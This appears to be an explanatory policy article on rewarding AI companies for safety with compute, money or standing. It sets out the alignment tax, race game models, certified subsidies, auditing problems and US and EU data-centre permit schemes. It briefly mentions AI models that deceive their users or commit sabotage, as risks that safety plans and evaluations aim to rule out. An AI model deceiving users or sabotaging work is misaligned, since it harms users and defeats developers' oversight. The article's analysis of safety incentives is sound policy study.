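# Rewarding AI companies for alignment and safety with compute, funding and reputation: how the schemes work and how they fail

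## What does it mean to reward a company for making AI safer?

Governments, charities and campaigners can try to influence the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by offering conditional rewards, which a company receives only if it meets a stated safety condition. The reward may be money, public standing or compute (the chips, data centres and processor time used to train and run AI systems). These schemes are aimed mainly at the few companies that train the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A reward is worth offering only if these companies would otherwise do too little about safety, and there are some economic reasons to expect that they would.

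### Why companies do too little on their own

In most industries a firm has three selfish reasons to make its products safe: customers avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages, and regulators set minimum standards. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that all three are weaker for AI. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, just as airline passengers cannot judge aviation software. Courts cannot collect more than a company owns, so a developer has little reason to consider damage from a catastrophe beyond the value of its assets. Regulators often lack the technical knowledge to write good rules, and companies can move abroad to escape bad ones. The developer also keeps the income from a more capable system, while much of the harm would fall on people who neither built nor bought it, which economists call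 a negative externality.

Competition adds to the problem. If the first company to market earns the most, each company gains by shifting effort from testing to speed, and its rivals then have reason to do the same. They may all finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but with more dangerous products. Drug companies race too, but Askell and colleagues suggest that regulation, liability and market pressure have kept them from racing to the bottom on safety by raising the minimum standard every firm must meet. The argument that competition makes products less safe depends on a real advantage to being first, and Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants sometimes do better because they can copy the leader's research.

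The paper sets out the choice as a simple game. A company can develop responsibly or cut corners, and it believes with probability *p* that its rival will be responsible. Responsible development is worth *a* if the rival is responsible too and *b* if the rival is not; cutting corners is worth *c* and *d* in the same two cases. The company chooses responsibility when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

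Suppose, for illustration, that *a* = 10, *b* = 2, *c* = 13 and *d* = 5. The two companies get 10 each if both are responsible and 5 each if both are careless, but either one gains 3 by cutting corners, whatever the other does. A reward that goes only to responsible companies adds its full value to their payoff, so here it would have to be worth more than 3. The required reward rises with the prize for winning, and the calculation fails if whoever gives the reward cannot tell a responsible company from a careless one. Formal race models add risk, differing abilities and uncertainty about rivals.

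People inside the companies describe much the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. Anthropic's safety framework is its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The original version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026 because, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

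A company has an obvious interest in an argument that releases it from an expensive promise, and by the policy's own account the situation it describes has not yet arisen. The pressure is not absolute either, since companies can evidently absorb some delay. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. It is harder to say how much more delay companies would accept, and in return for what.

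### The safety tax

That cost is called the safety tax or alignment tax. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. On the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, markovial and Dakara define the tax as the extra cost of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. They warn that the word "tax" is misleading. The developer bears the cost as staff time, additional compute or weaker performance, and no government collects it.

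In the 2022 essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, described three ways that aligning a model can burden its developer. A performance tax is a loss of ability, which Leike measures by the extra compute needed to recover it. If a model must answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match its unaligned counterpart, the tax is 100%. A development tax covers the researchers, compute and human feedback needed for alignment. For InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Leike guessed this at 5–20% of the cost of developing the underlying model, GPT-3. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment adds before release, which was about nine months for InstructGPT and about three by the time Leike wrote. These figures are dated, but the commercial argument still applies. Leike thought that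 even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch suppliers.

Sometimes there is no alignment tax. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to models of similar size without its alignment training, because a model that follows instructions is more useful. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) explains mathematically how this can happen. The theory treats safety as one direction in the space of a model's internal states and capabilities as a set of other directions. The tax rate, τ, is the squared length of the part of the (unit-length) safety direction that lies within the space the capability directions span. It ranges from 0, where the developer can improve safety without affecting capability, to 1, where changing one always changes the other. If training can shift the model's internal states by at most *B*, the safety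 gain available without affecting capability is *B*√(1 − τ), so a tax rate of 0.36 still allows 80% of the maximum gain. Where the directions point the same way, improving capability also improves safety, and the tax is negative. The theory assumes that models store these properties as straight-line directions, and it leaves out staff time and delay.

What a reward achieves depends on the size of the alignment tax. Even without a reward, companies will adopt a safety measure that also pleases customers, so rewarding it has no additionality, meaning it causes no safety work beyond what they would have done anyway. Rewards are useful for measures that require the developer to give something up. The entry *Alignment tax* on the Effective Altruism Forum credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses to the tax, finding ways to pay it and finding ways to reduce it. Rewards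 to companies mostly help to pay it, while grants for research on alignment methods that require smaller sacrifices help to reduce it.

### What a scheme consists of

A reward differs from the older tools of regulation because a company can decline it. A mandate binds every company in its scope, a fine punishes those that disobey, and liability makes a company pay after its product has hurt someone. The least careful developers may be the most likely to decline a reward, since they would have to change the most.

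| Reward | Who can give it | What a company might receive | What an outside researcher might receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Governments, chip makers, cloud providers | Early or cheaper access to new chips | Free processor time for safety experiments |
| Money | Governments, charities, customers | Tax credits, contracts | Grants, prizes |
| Public standing | Governments, rating groups, the press, professional peers | Awards, good grades | Honours, recognition from colleagues |

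A reward's effect depends on who receives it. A university team given free compute may discover a safety method that every developer can use, but the grant doesn't change developers' incentives to cut corners on safety.

Whatever the benefit and whoever receives it, a scheme has five parts:

1. The reward is what the recipient gets.
2. The condition is what the recipient must do or achieve.
3. The evidence is the set of accounts, documents or test results that bear on the condition.
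4. The verifier is the body that examines the evidence and decides whether the recipient has met the condition.
5. The consequence of failure is what the recipient loses, such as the next payment, the last one, or nothing.

Some of these can easily be missing, as an agreement of September 2026 shows. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes a voluntary accord between President Trump and the heads of leading AI and chip companies. The condition is that each company set up "robust internal controls". The evidence is reports from internal and external auditors, and the verifiers are the external auditor and a committee of the company's own board. The reward is vague. It may be presidential goodwill and a delay in legislation, since the accord leaves any conversion into law for later. Trump called the agreement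 "morally binding", which suggests that there is no formal penalty for failure.

The conditions for a reward come in three kinds. An input condition covers what a company puts in, such as spending a tenth of its research budget on alignment. A process condition covers how the company works, such as publishing a safety framework and letting an auditor check whether staff follow it. A result condition covers the AI system itself, such as a model refusing 99% of requests for help with building a weapon in a standard test. Spending is comparatively easy to count, but a company can spend a lot and discover nothing, or relabel existing work so that it qualifies. A company can also have all its documents in order and still make a dangerous product. Results are closest to what the reward is meant to encourage, but a test covers only a sample of what a model might do, so even a test score is a proxy,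 a measurable stand-in for safety.

Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. Once a test score earns money, developers have reason to train for the test, and the score can rise without any improvement in safety. Some proxies are poor even before anyone pays for them. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) cites studies in which scores on safety tests largely track general capability, so a company could earn a reward for those scores just by building a stronger model.

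The condition must also specify the right kind of safety. Safety is the broad term for reducing harm from AI systems, and alignment is one part of it. Security here means protecting models and data centres from theft and intrusion, though Askell and colleagues also use the word to cover misuse. A well-guarded data centre can house a model that deceives its users, and a thief can copy a well-aligned model and retrain it for other ends. Anthropic therefore lists security and alignment separately in its safety plans. Under security it asks for an argument that outsiders cannot steal a model, and under alignment for an argument that the model will not itself commit sabotage. A government that gives chips to companies for strong security may not be rewarding any alignment research.

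### The case for rewards over mandates

The idea of rewarding AI safety with compute goes back at least to 2019, when Askell and colleagues ended a paper with a list of possible incentives: praise and criticism, economic benefits, legal penalties, and incentives specific to AI, such as "early access to the latest generation of computing power". They did not say who should grant the access or what a company should do to earn it.

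Arbel's April 2026 essay makes a fuller case. It proposes "catalytic regulation", a family of rewards that includes tax credits, preference in government purchasing, and honours. The case rests on four premises about the United States.

One premise of the case for rewards is that Washington has little appetite for mandates, because it sees AI as a contest with China and industry lobbies against restrictions, whereas senators could support a tax credit without voting to restrict American firms. Events since April have weakened the claim about industry. VandeHei and Allen report that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a government power to block the training or release of models, while OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. But Washington still has little appetite for mandates.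 Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay calling for a slowdown, Congress had passed no new law, and David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. Arbel also holds that the case for rewards grows stronger as the race intensifies. That may be true politically, but the arithmetic of the game above implies that a company also gives up more by holding back in a fiercer race.

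Arbel also assumes that nobody yet knows what a good mandate would require. AI has no equivalent of the three-point seat belt, a proven safety measure that a law could require, and rewards could pay for the search for one. Anthropic's (2026) explanation of its February revision offers some support. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory trials finish after stronger models have appeared. This uncertainty hampers rewards too, because a prize needs a definition of safe conduct as much as a law does. Arbel proposes starting with common-sense requirements and revising them once or twice a year. That is a reasonable but partial answer, though companies can at least ignore a badly designed reward, unlike a badly designed mandate.

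The premise about culture is less secure. Arbel argues that rewards strengthen the people inside a company who already care about safety, and that good habits can come before regulation. One example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Askell and colleagues compare the institute with Responsible Care, a less successful programme in the chemical industry, and suggest that the institute may have done better because a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, could monitor it and impose real sanctions. Arbel's other example is Volvo, which made the three-point belt standard in 1959, nine years before American law required seat belts in new cars. Volvo hoped to sell cars to buyers who could see the belt for themselves, but buyers of AI cannot see safety features so easily.

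Arbel sees little downside to rewards because they are cheap and "foreclose nothing". But Askell and colleagues note that industries sometimes regulate themselves to forestall government rules, and a company could point to a reward scheme for the same purpose. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that regulation works by changing what is profitable, but doubts that the companies winning the race should police it. A legislature could partly address the concern about forestalling rules by giving a scheme an end date, or by stating in it that the condition for the reward will later become a legal minimum for every developer.

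## When does a reward make a race between AI companies safer?

The game above shows how large a reward must be to keep one company careful if nothing else changes. But the reward also affects the company's rivals. Cheap compute makes a developer a stronger competitor, and other developers may respond by cutting their own safety work. In some economic and game-theoretic models that include these reactions, unconditional help makes a disaster more likely.

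### How companies divide their compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled a race between companies that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A company that puts *X*ₚ units of compute into performance and *X*ₛ units into safety achieves performance *P* and safety *S*:

*P* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

*S* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α ÷ *P*^θ

*A* and *B* measure how productive the company is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. If α is 0.5, for example, a company needs four times the compute to double its safety. The exponent θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its capability grows, so a high θ means a heavy safety tax. *S* is the odds that the company avoids causing a disaster, so *S* = 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90% chance.

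Each company's expected payoff is

*u* = σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ).

- σ is the probability that no company causes a disaster. It is the product of every company's own chance of avoiding one, *S*/(1 + *S*).
- *q* is the company's chance of winning the race, which equals its performance divided by the total performance of all the companies. The prize is worth 1, so σ*q* is the company's expected winnings.
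- *d* is what a disaster would cost this company, whichever company caused it.
- *r* is the price of a unit of compute, so the last term is the company's compute bill.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no company can gain by changing its own choice alone. Jensen and colleagues could not solve for it with algebra, so they wrote a program that adjusts each company's spending to its rivals' spending until no company would change its own. They tested each general claim at many settings. Their claims generalize from these calculations, so a counterexample could exist at a setting they did not try.

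An invented example shows the pressure at work. Two companies each spend 0.1 on compute, a disaster would cost each of them 1, and α, β and θ are all 0.5. A careful company puts 76% of its compute into safety and has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. A careless one puts in 45%, which cuts that chance to 85% but raises its performance by half, so it beats a careful rival 60% of the time. The row company's payoffs are:

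| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.115 | −0.029 |
| Careless | 0.124 | −0.016 |

A careless company does slightly better in both columns. If these are the only two options, both companies are careless in equilibrium. Each then expects to lose money, and the chance of a disaster rises from 19% to 28%.

### When cheaper compute helps

A government that wants more safety work might start by making compute cheaper for everyone. Suppose companies then buy *c* times as much and divide it in the same proportions as before. The formulas for *P* and *S* imply that the odds of safety change by a factor of *c*^(α − θβ), which is greater than 1 only if α is greater than θβ. Cheaper compute therefore makes the race safer only if the extra safety work reduces the danger by more than the more capable systems increase it.

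With α and β at 0.5, doubling the compute of a company that starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster raises that chance to 91.5% if θ is 0.5, but lowers it to 88.3% if θ is 1.5. Companies may divide their compute differently when its price changes, but Jensen and colleagues found that the same condition holds in equilibrium when the companies are identical. If θ is greater than α/β, a government would do better to make compute more expensive.

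Nobody knows the true value of θ. There is good evidence that performance grows with compute as the formula assumes, but Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less research on safety, and only some safety benchmarks follow the same pattern.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, extra resources for each firm always bring AGI forward, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. When there are few, each expects to profit from AGI and can put part of the extra resources into safety. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, and the effect on risk reverses. Whether a general compute subsidy makes the race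 safer therefore depends on the number of competitors as well as on θ.

### Helping one company

In the model of Jensen and colleagues, one apparently sure way to buy safety is to give a single company an enormous subsidy. Once its rivals can't realistically compete, the company no longer needs to spend heavily on performance and can use its subsidized compute for safety. As its price of compute falls towards zero, the probability of avoiding disaster approaches 100%. This result depends on the prize being fixed, because a company that wanted a more capable system for its own sake would keep spending on performance after its rivals dropped out. The policy would also create a monopoly, which the model doesn't count as a harm.

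A modest subsidy can make a race less safe. If it gives one company a small lead, the others may trade safety for performance to catch up. A small lead may be worse for safety than an even race, according to *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain summary of the paper. Jensen and colleagues tested a half-price offer to one of two companies, where one was twice as productive as the other at performance work. When the safety tax was moderately high, the offer helped most when it went to the stronger company, because it relieved the pressure on the leader. When the tax was very high, subsidising neither company was best.

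In the model, favouring the more careful company is the better choice only in some cases. Jensen and colleagues considered two kinds of careful company, one of which believes that safety is hard to achieve. Subsidising that kind is the better choice if its rival believes that safety is trivially easy and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. The result no longer holds if any competitor can cause one.

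The other kind of careful company expects to lose more in a disaster, so its *d* is higher. In the calculations, subsidising its less careful rival often improves safety more. Competitive pressure makes a careless company sacrifice much more safety than a careful one, so relieving that pressure on the careless company can do more good. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, a blog post from the same project, reports this result for most of the settings it explores, including one in which the careful company is also better at safety work. The post tentatively attributes the result to the assumption that a company can cause a disaster without winning. Under that assumption, a losing company has no reason to withdraw and takes more risk instead. The assumption is plausible for AI, since several companies train and run very capable systems at the same time. The result is too sensitive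 to the settings to justify subsidising careless companies, but it is a reason to doubt that a good reputation alone should qualify a company for cheap compute.

### Attaching a condition

*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of follow-up work with Trager and Emery-Xu, compares three policies that depend on what companies do:

1. A targeted subsidy lowers the price of compute for safety research only.
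2. A certified subsidy lowers the price of all a company's compute, but only if an auditor finds that its spending plan will meet a set level of safety.
3. A penalty falls on any company that misses that level, and a company that meets it receives nothing.

Targeted subsidies, certified subsidies and penalties all do better than a subsidy that companies can spend as they like. Certified subsidies and penalties also cost much less than targeted subsidies and produce much more safety.

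The invented example above suggests why. If its rival is careless, a company gains about 0.013 by being careless too, so a policy must outweigh that gain. An unconditional discount on the same quantity of compute is worth as much to a careless company as to a careful one, so it changes nothing. A targeted subsidy gives the careful company more, but the careless one still collects the discount on the safety work it does. The discount would therefore have to be about 42%, at a cost of 0.031 for each careful company. A certified subsidy gives the careless company nothing, so it needs to be worth only a little over 0.013, or 13% of the compute bill. A penalty of the same size has the same effect, and nobody pays it if everyone complies. The targeted subsidy costs more than twice as much as the certified one because most of it pays for safety work that companies would have done anyway.

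Companies might welcome such a penalty if it also binds their rivals, because each expects to do better when both are careful (0.115 in the example) than when both are careless (−0.016). *Roles for third parties* adds that companies may prefer a severe penalty if a mild one would not restrain their competitors. In an account of the AGI model, the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI executives who ask for regulation while investing billions. The November proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI fit this explanation, but they also fit Sacks's charge of regulatory capture.

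A certified subsidy also differs from choosing a company with a good record because the auditor judges how safe the company will be after it receives the money. A company that would relax its safety efforts once subsidized does not qualify. If every company can qualify, no company has an extra reason to take risks because it was excluded. But a company that declines the subsidy still faces a competitor with more resources, so it is again under pressure to catch up.

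The more serious difficulty is that spending determines safety exactly in the model, so an auditor who knew *A*, α and θ could calculate the level of safety from a budget. A real auditor knows none of them, so a certificate based on spending plans would be an input condition, with the same weaknesses as any other input condition.

### When unsafe development spreads

The compute model finds where rational companies would settle. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, instead used evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when competitors copy whoever is doing well. Two companies from a larger population meet in a race of many rounds. In each round a company either develops safely, which costs *c* and moves it forward one step, or unsafely, which costs nothing and moves it *s* steps,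 where *s* is greater than 1. The companies share a market income of *b* in proportion to their speed. The row company's payoff in each round is:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* |
| Unsafe | *sb*/(*s* + 1) | *b*/2 |

The first company to finish *W* steps also wins a large prize, *B*, and companies that finish together share it. If a company that has been unsafe throughout wins or ties, then with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned.

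If the prize is much larger than the income from each round, *b* and *c* hardly matter. The average payoffs per round become simple when the unit is *B*/2*W*, which is what each company earns when both are safe:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 2*s*(1 − *p*) | *s*(1 − *p*) |

An unsafe company that meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, which accounts for the 2. It also finishes in fewer rounds, which accounts for the *s*.

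Companies as a group earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe when 1 > *s*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. But safe behaviour spreads more easily than unsafe behaviour only if it earns more in total against a safe rival and an unsafe one. That requires 1 + 0 > 2*s*(1 − *p*) + *s*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). When *p* is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), a range Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, unsafe development spreads even though all the companies would earn more if everyone were safe.

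If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, *s* is 1.5 and the zone runs from a disaster probability of about 33% to about 78%. At 60%, a company earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does: 1.2 instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 0.6 instead of nothing against an unsafe one. Everyone therefore becomes unsafe and earns 0.6, when they would each earn 1 if all were safe. Above 78%, the risk to a company's own winnings is enough to make safe behaviour spread. Including companies that start safe and then copy their rival's last move does not change the result, although such tit-for-tat play often sustains cooperation in other repeated games.

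The same arithmetic shows how large a reward an outside funder would need to offer. If every safe company receives an extra *R* per round, safe behaviour spreads when 1 + 2*R* is greater than 3*s*(1 − *p*). At a speed of 1.5 and a disaster probability of 60%, *R* must be more than 0.4, or 40% of what a company earns in a race where both are safe. That income is a share of the prize, so a reward that works in a small market could be far too small when the prize is very valuable.

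### Rewards and punishments between companies

In Han and colleagues' model, safe companies reward other safe companies by speeding up their development and punish unsafe ones by slowing them down. A reward might be sharing knowledge or lending staff, and a punishment might be refusing to collaborate or reporting misconduct to the authorities. Either action also slows the company that takes it. The model does not include an outside funder.

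Punishment usually reduces unsafe development in the dilemma zone at least as well as reward does, and it can work even if the punisher loses as much speed as the offender. A reward helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the giver loses *x* and the recipient gains *y*, companies that give rewards can compete with unsafe ones when the disaster probability *p* is greater than 1 − (1 + *y* − *x*)/(3*s*). With *s* at 1.5, a reward that slows the giver by 1.5 and speeds up the recipient by 3 lowers this threshold from 78% to 44%. At a disaster probability of 75%, rewards of that size reduced unsafe development more than punishments did.

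Companies that give rewards always do worse than safe companies that accept rewards but give none, so they stay rare even where they help safe behaviour spread. A government or charity would not have this problem because it is not in the race.

When the risk is low, punishment can make companies too cautious. With *s* at 1.5 and a disaster probability below 33%, companies earn more on average if everyone is unsafe, because the extra speed is worth more than the occasional loss. Rewards don't change behaviour in this range, but strong punishment still pushes companies towards safety. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. They conclude that rewards are the better choice while the level of risk is unknown, and that punishment may be better once the risk is known to be high.

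That conclusion supports the case for rewards, but it depends heavily on who suffers in a disaster, because the calculation counts only the companies' earnings. If outsiders also lose *h* times what the company loses in each disaster, the point at which safe development becomes better for everyone falls from 1 − 1/*s* to (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *h*). With *s* at 1.5 and outsiders losing nine times as much as the company, it falls from 33% to about 3%. Most of the supposed over-regulation would then be sensible, and a reward that didn't change companies' behaviour in that range would have failed.

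An experiment gives another reason for caution about these thresholds. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a similar game in pairs, with an unsafe speed of 1.5. A player who was always unsafe and won or tied had a 10%, 60% or 90% risk of losing everything. Those risks lie below, inside and above the dilemma zone, but players often chose to be unsafe even at 90%, and the planned comparison of 60% with 90% found no significant difference. Later choices depended more on what the opponent had just done, and players who fell behind tended to take more risks. These two patterns come from exploratory analysis, so they are weaker evidence than a planned test.

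If companies behave in the same way, a reward that would be enough for a purely rational company may not be enough for one that is losing. But real companies have boards, investors and far more at stake, and the experiment offered no rewards. Language models seem to be poor substitutes for human players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which extends the game to more than two companies, reports that leading language models adopt more extreme policies than people do.

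### When everyone shares the disaster

In the evolutionary model, a company can protect itself from disaster by being safe, but a catastrophe caused by advanced AI might harm careful companies too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines a race in which the catastrophe strikes every competitor, no matter which one causes it. Under ordinary investment theory, a company should wait when a mistake would be very expensive. In this race, the harm from the catastrophe cancels out of each company's decision, because waiting does not protect it from a rival's mistake. Greater danger therefore does not make any company more careful, so the whole incentive for caution has to come from a reward or penalty.

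Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a less extreme version in which each of *N* identical companies takes account of one *N*th of the danger its speed adds. The model covers a period in which AI speeds up AI research, from systems that automate programming to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. Three companies each start with half their compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and the rest serving customers. Gan takes the 75% starting probability of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as an illustration.

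Gan's model shows how a reward for safety spending could reduce risk less than hoped. If every company has to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the probability of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. The companies also raise capability research to 75% of their compute, because the added safety research makes moving fast less dangerous. With the same safety spending and a common limit on capability research, the probability falls to 4.1%. Gan applies the result to the September accord with the White House, which puts no limit on speed.

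The model probably overstates how much companies would offset the extra safety work. It ignores the value of income from customers, so companies can put all their remaining compute into the race. Real companies that did this would run short of money. Even so, a fall of 21 percentage points would be a large benefit. In Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a single company takes its extra safety compute from customers and leaves capability research at its original pace. If it does much of the safety work early, the probability falls from 75% to 51%. A condition that requires more safety spending might therefore also need to specify which other use of compute should shrink.

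In Han and colleagues' model, a reward that helps a safe company move faster has no downside, but in Gan's model moving faster is itself dangerous, because capabilities arrive before safety researchers have learned enough. If Gan's model is right, giving careful companies extra compute could undo part of what the condition achieves, unless the condition also governs how they use the compute.

### More companies, and companies that decline

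Games with only two companies may understate the danger. In Gan's main calculation, each company puts 11% of its compute into capability research when there are two companies, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four or five. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. A reward large enough to make a race between two companies safer may fail with five, and a reward that draws new companies into the race could increase the danger.

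Competition among the businesses that buy access to AI models can have the opposite effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a supplier whose business customers bear costs when a model is unsafe. The supplier can charge them more for a safer model, and competition among them generally leads it to invest more in safety. Subsidies paid by the regulator raise that investment further. The paper assumes that nothing disrupts the market, whereas the race models assume that one company is about to win it. A subsidy could therefore improve ordinary product safety but do little to slow a race for AGI.

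Models differ on what happens when only one company accepts a reward and becomes more careful. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a company that credibly commits to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan found a weaker response. When one of three companies almost stops capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the industry gets only 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. In the compute-pricing model, rivals of a subsidised careful company may cut corners to catch up. Gan's rivals slow down more readily when the prize is large compared with what a company is worth without it, so the effect may vary by market. A funder has less reason to expect a safer race if it can enrol only one developer than if it can enrol them all.

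### When nobody can see who is careful

In the evolutionary model, a company sees its rival's last move and rewards or punishes it in the next round, but real AI developers' choices are hard to observe. Gan's paper on compute allocation notes that outsiders can measure how much compute a company uses more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research, and that honest safety research can also make a system more capable. *Trust or Check* (2026), which models developers, users and regulators, finds that developers have a strong incentive to be safe only if monitoring is affordable and penalties are meaningful.

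An auditor's mistakes quickly increase the reward needed to make care worthwhile. In the earlier example, a certified subsidy had to be worth 13% of a company's compute bill. If careless companies pass the audit half the time, they collect half the subsidy on average, so it has to be twice as large. If they pass nine times out of ten, it has to exceed the entire compute bill.

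## How can access to compute be tied to safety?

Counting a company's chips is much easier than judging whether the company is careful, which an auditor may struggle to do. Only a few firms make advanced AI chips, and developers often cannot get as many as they want. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated that building a data centre in 2024 cost about $45,000 for each H100, then a leading Nvidia chip. A government can also withhold compute, unlike a published safety technique, from a company that fails a condition. It can refuse the company an export licence, a lease or an account on a public computer.

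As in the race models, a company rewarded with compute may use it to build more powerful systems, and counting its chips does not show whether it has. Any condition attached to the compute therefore has to improve safety enough to outweigh that risk.

Governments have attached conditions to data centre sites and power supplies, and to chip exports. They also set the terms of access to computers they fund.

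### Land, power and permits

The largest developers can pay for chips but often have to wait for electricity, so the most useful thing a government can offer them is faster access to power. A new American transmission line takes ten years on average, according to IFP. Spread over four years, an H100 and its share of the data centre cost about $11,250 a year, and the power to run it costs about $560, or 5% of that. If the chip sits idle for a month for lack of power, the company wastes about $940, more than it would save from a year of free electricity.

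President Biden made an offer of this kind in his last week in office. The White House's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), usually known as Executive Order 14141, told the Departments of Defense and Energy to look for at least three federal sites each. Private companies would lease the sites and build data centres capable of training the most advanced models. The reward was the land and priority for federal permits, but the companies would pay market rent and all the construction costs.

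The lease required companies to follow standards for protecting the site, its equipment and the models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would help choose the standards, and the two departments would write them into the lease. Data centre owners or operators also had to sign an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, the agency's testing body for advanced AI. The agreement would provide for joint research and evaluations of "national-security or other significant risks" in any model a company developed, ran or stored at the site.

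The evaluation agreement was a fairly mild process condition. A company had to cooperate with the tests, but the lease terms set no result that a model had to reach and no consequence if it did badly. The terms did not mention alignment, though "other significant risks" could have included a model that deceives its users. According to the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), evaluators would examine how useful each model was for national security as well as how risky it was.

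Companies also had to match their electricity use hour by hour with new clean power, support American chip manufacturing and plan to offer spare compute to start-ups. Each requirement gave developers another reason to build on private land, where the lease terms did not apply.

The departments were supposed to announce the winning bids by 30 June 2025. President Trump revoked the order on 23 July, before any company could have built a data centre under it. The replacement, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), offers more and asks for less. It provides for loans, grants and tax incentives as well as federal land and faster environmental reviews. A project can qualify in any of four ways:

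- The sponsor commits at least $500 million in capital spending, as determined by the Secretary of Commerce.
- The project adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load.
- The project protects national security.
- The Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

Leases on military bases are still subject to security considerations, but the order doesn't require companies to protect their model weights or let anyone test their models. The reward now depends mainly on size and official favour.

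IFP published its own proposal between the two orders, calling for "special compute zones" where the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, about 50 times the size of the largest at the time. In return, companies would secure their supply chains, staff, hardware and networks against the most sophisticated attackers, such as hackers working for the Chinese state. Officials would help by vetting staff and testing the data centres' defences with attempted break-ins. IFP justifies the exchange by arguing that competition discourages companies from spending on security, just as it discourages spending on safety in the race models.

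IFP criticized Order 14141 for doing too little to speed up permits, insisting on clean power, and setting security requirements that were too weak. The July order speeds up reviews and supports gas and coal plants, but it removes the security requirements instead of strengthening them.

For enforcement, IFP points to the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor factories. Under it, the Commerce Department can demand regular security reports from recipients and take money back from those that break the terms. A scheme based on permits needs a similar power, because a company has less reason to keep its promises once it has its permit. One advantage of the leases under Order 14141 was that a landlord keeps leverage over a tenant for longer.

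The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has adapted the idea for the European Union. CFG's *AI data centres in Europe* proposes a regulation that would require most member states to create at least one zone. Authorities would decide on permits within 180 days, compared with more than two years in most countries now. Operators would need certified sustainability plans, and security would have three tiers:

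1. Most commercial work would need basic controls, such as encrypted model weights and security training for staff.
2. Sensitive work, such as training large models, would also need penetration tests and automatic detection of unusual activity.
3. Work critical to national security would need protections built into the hardware, and intelligence agencies would vet the staff.

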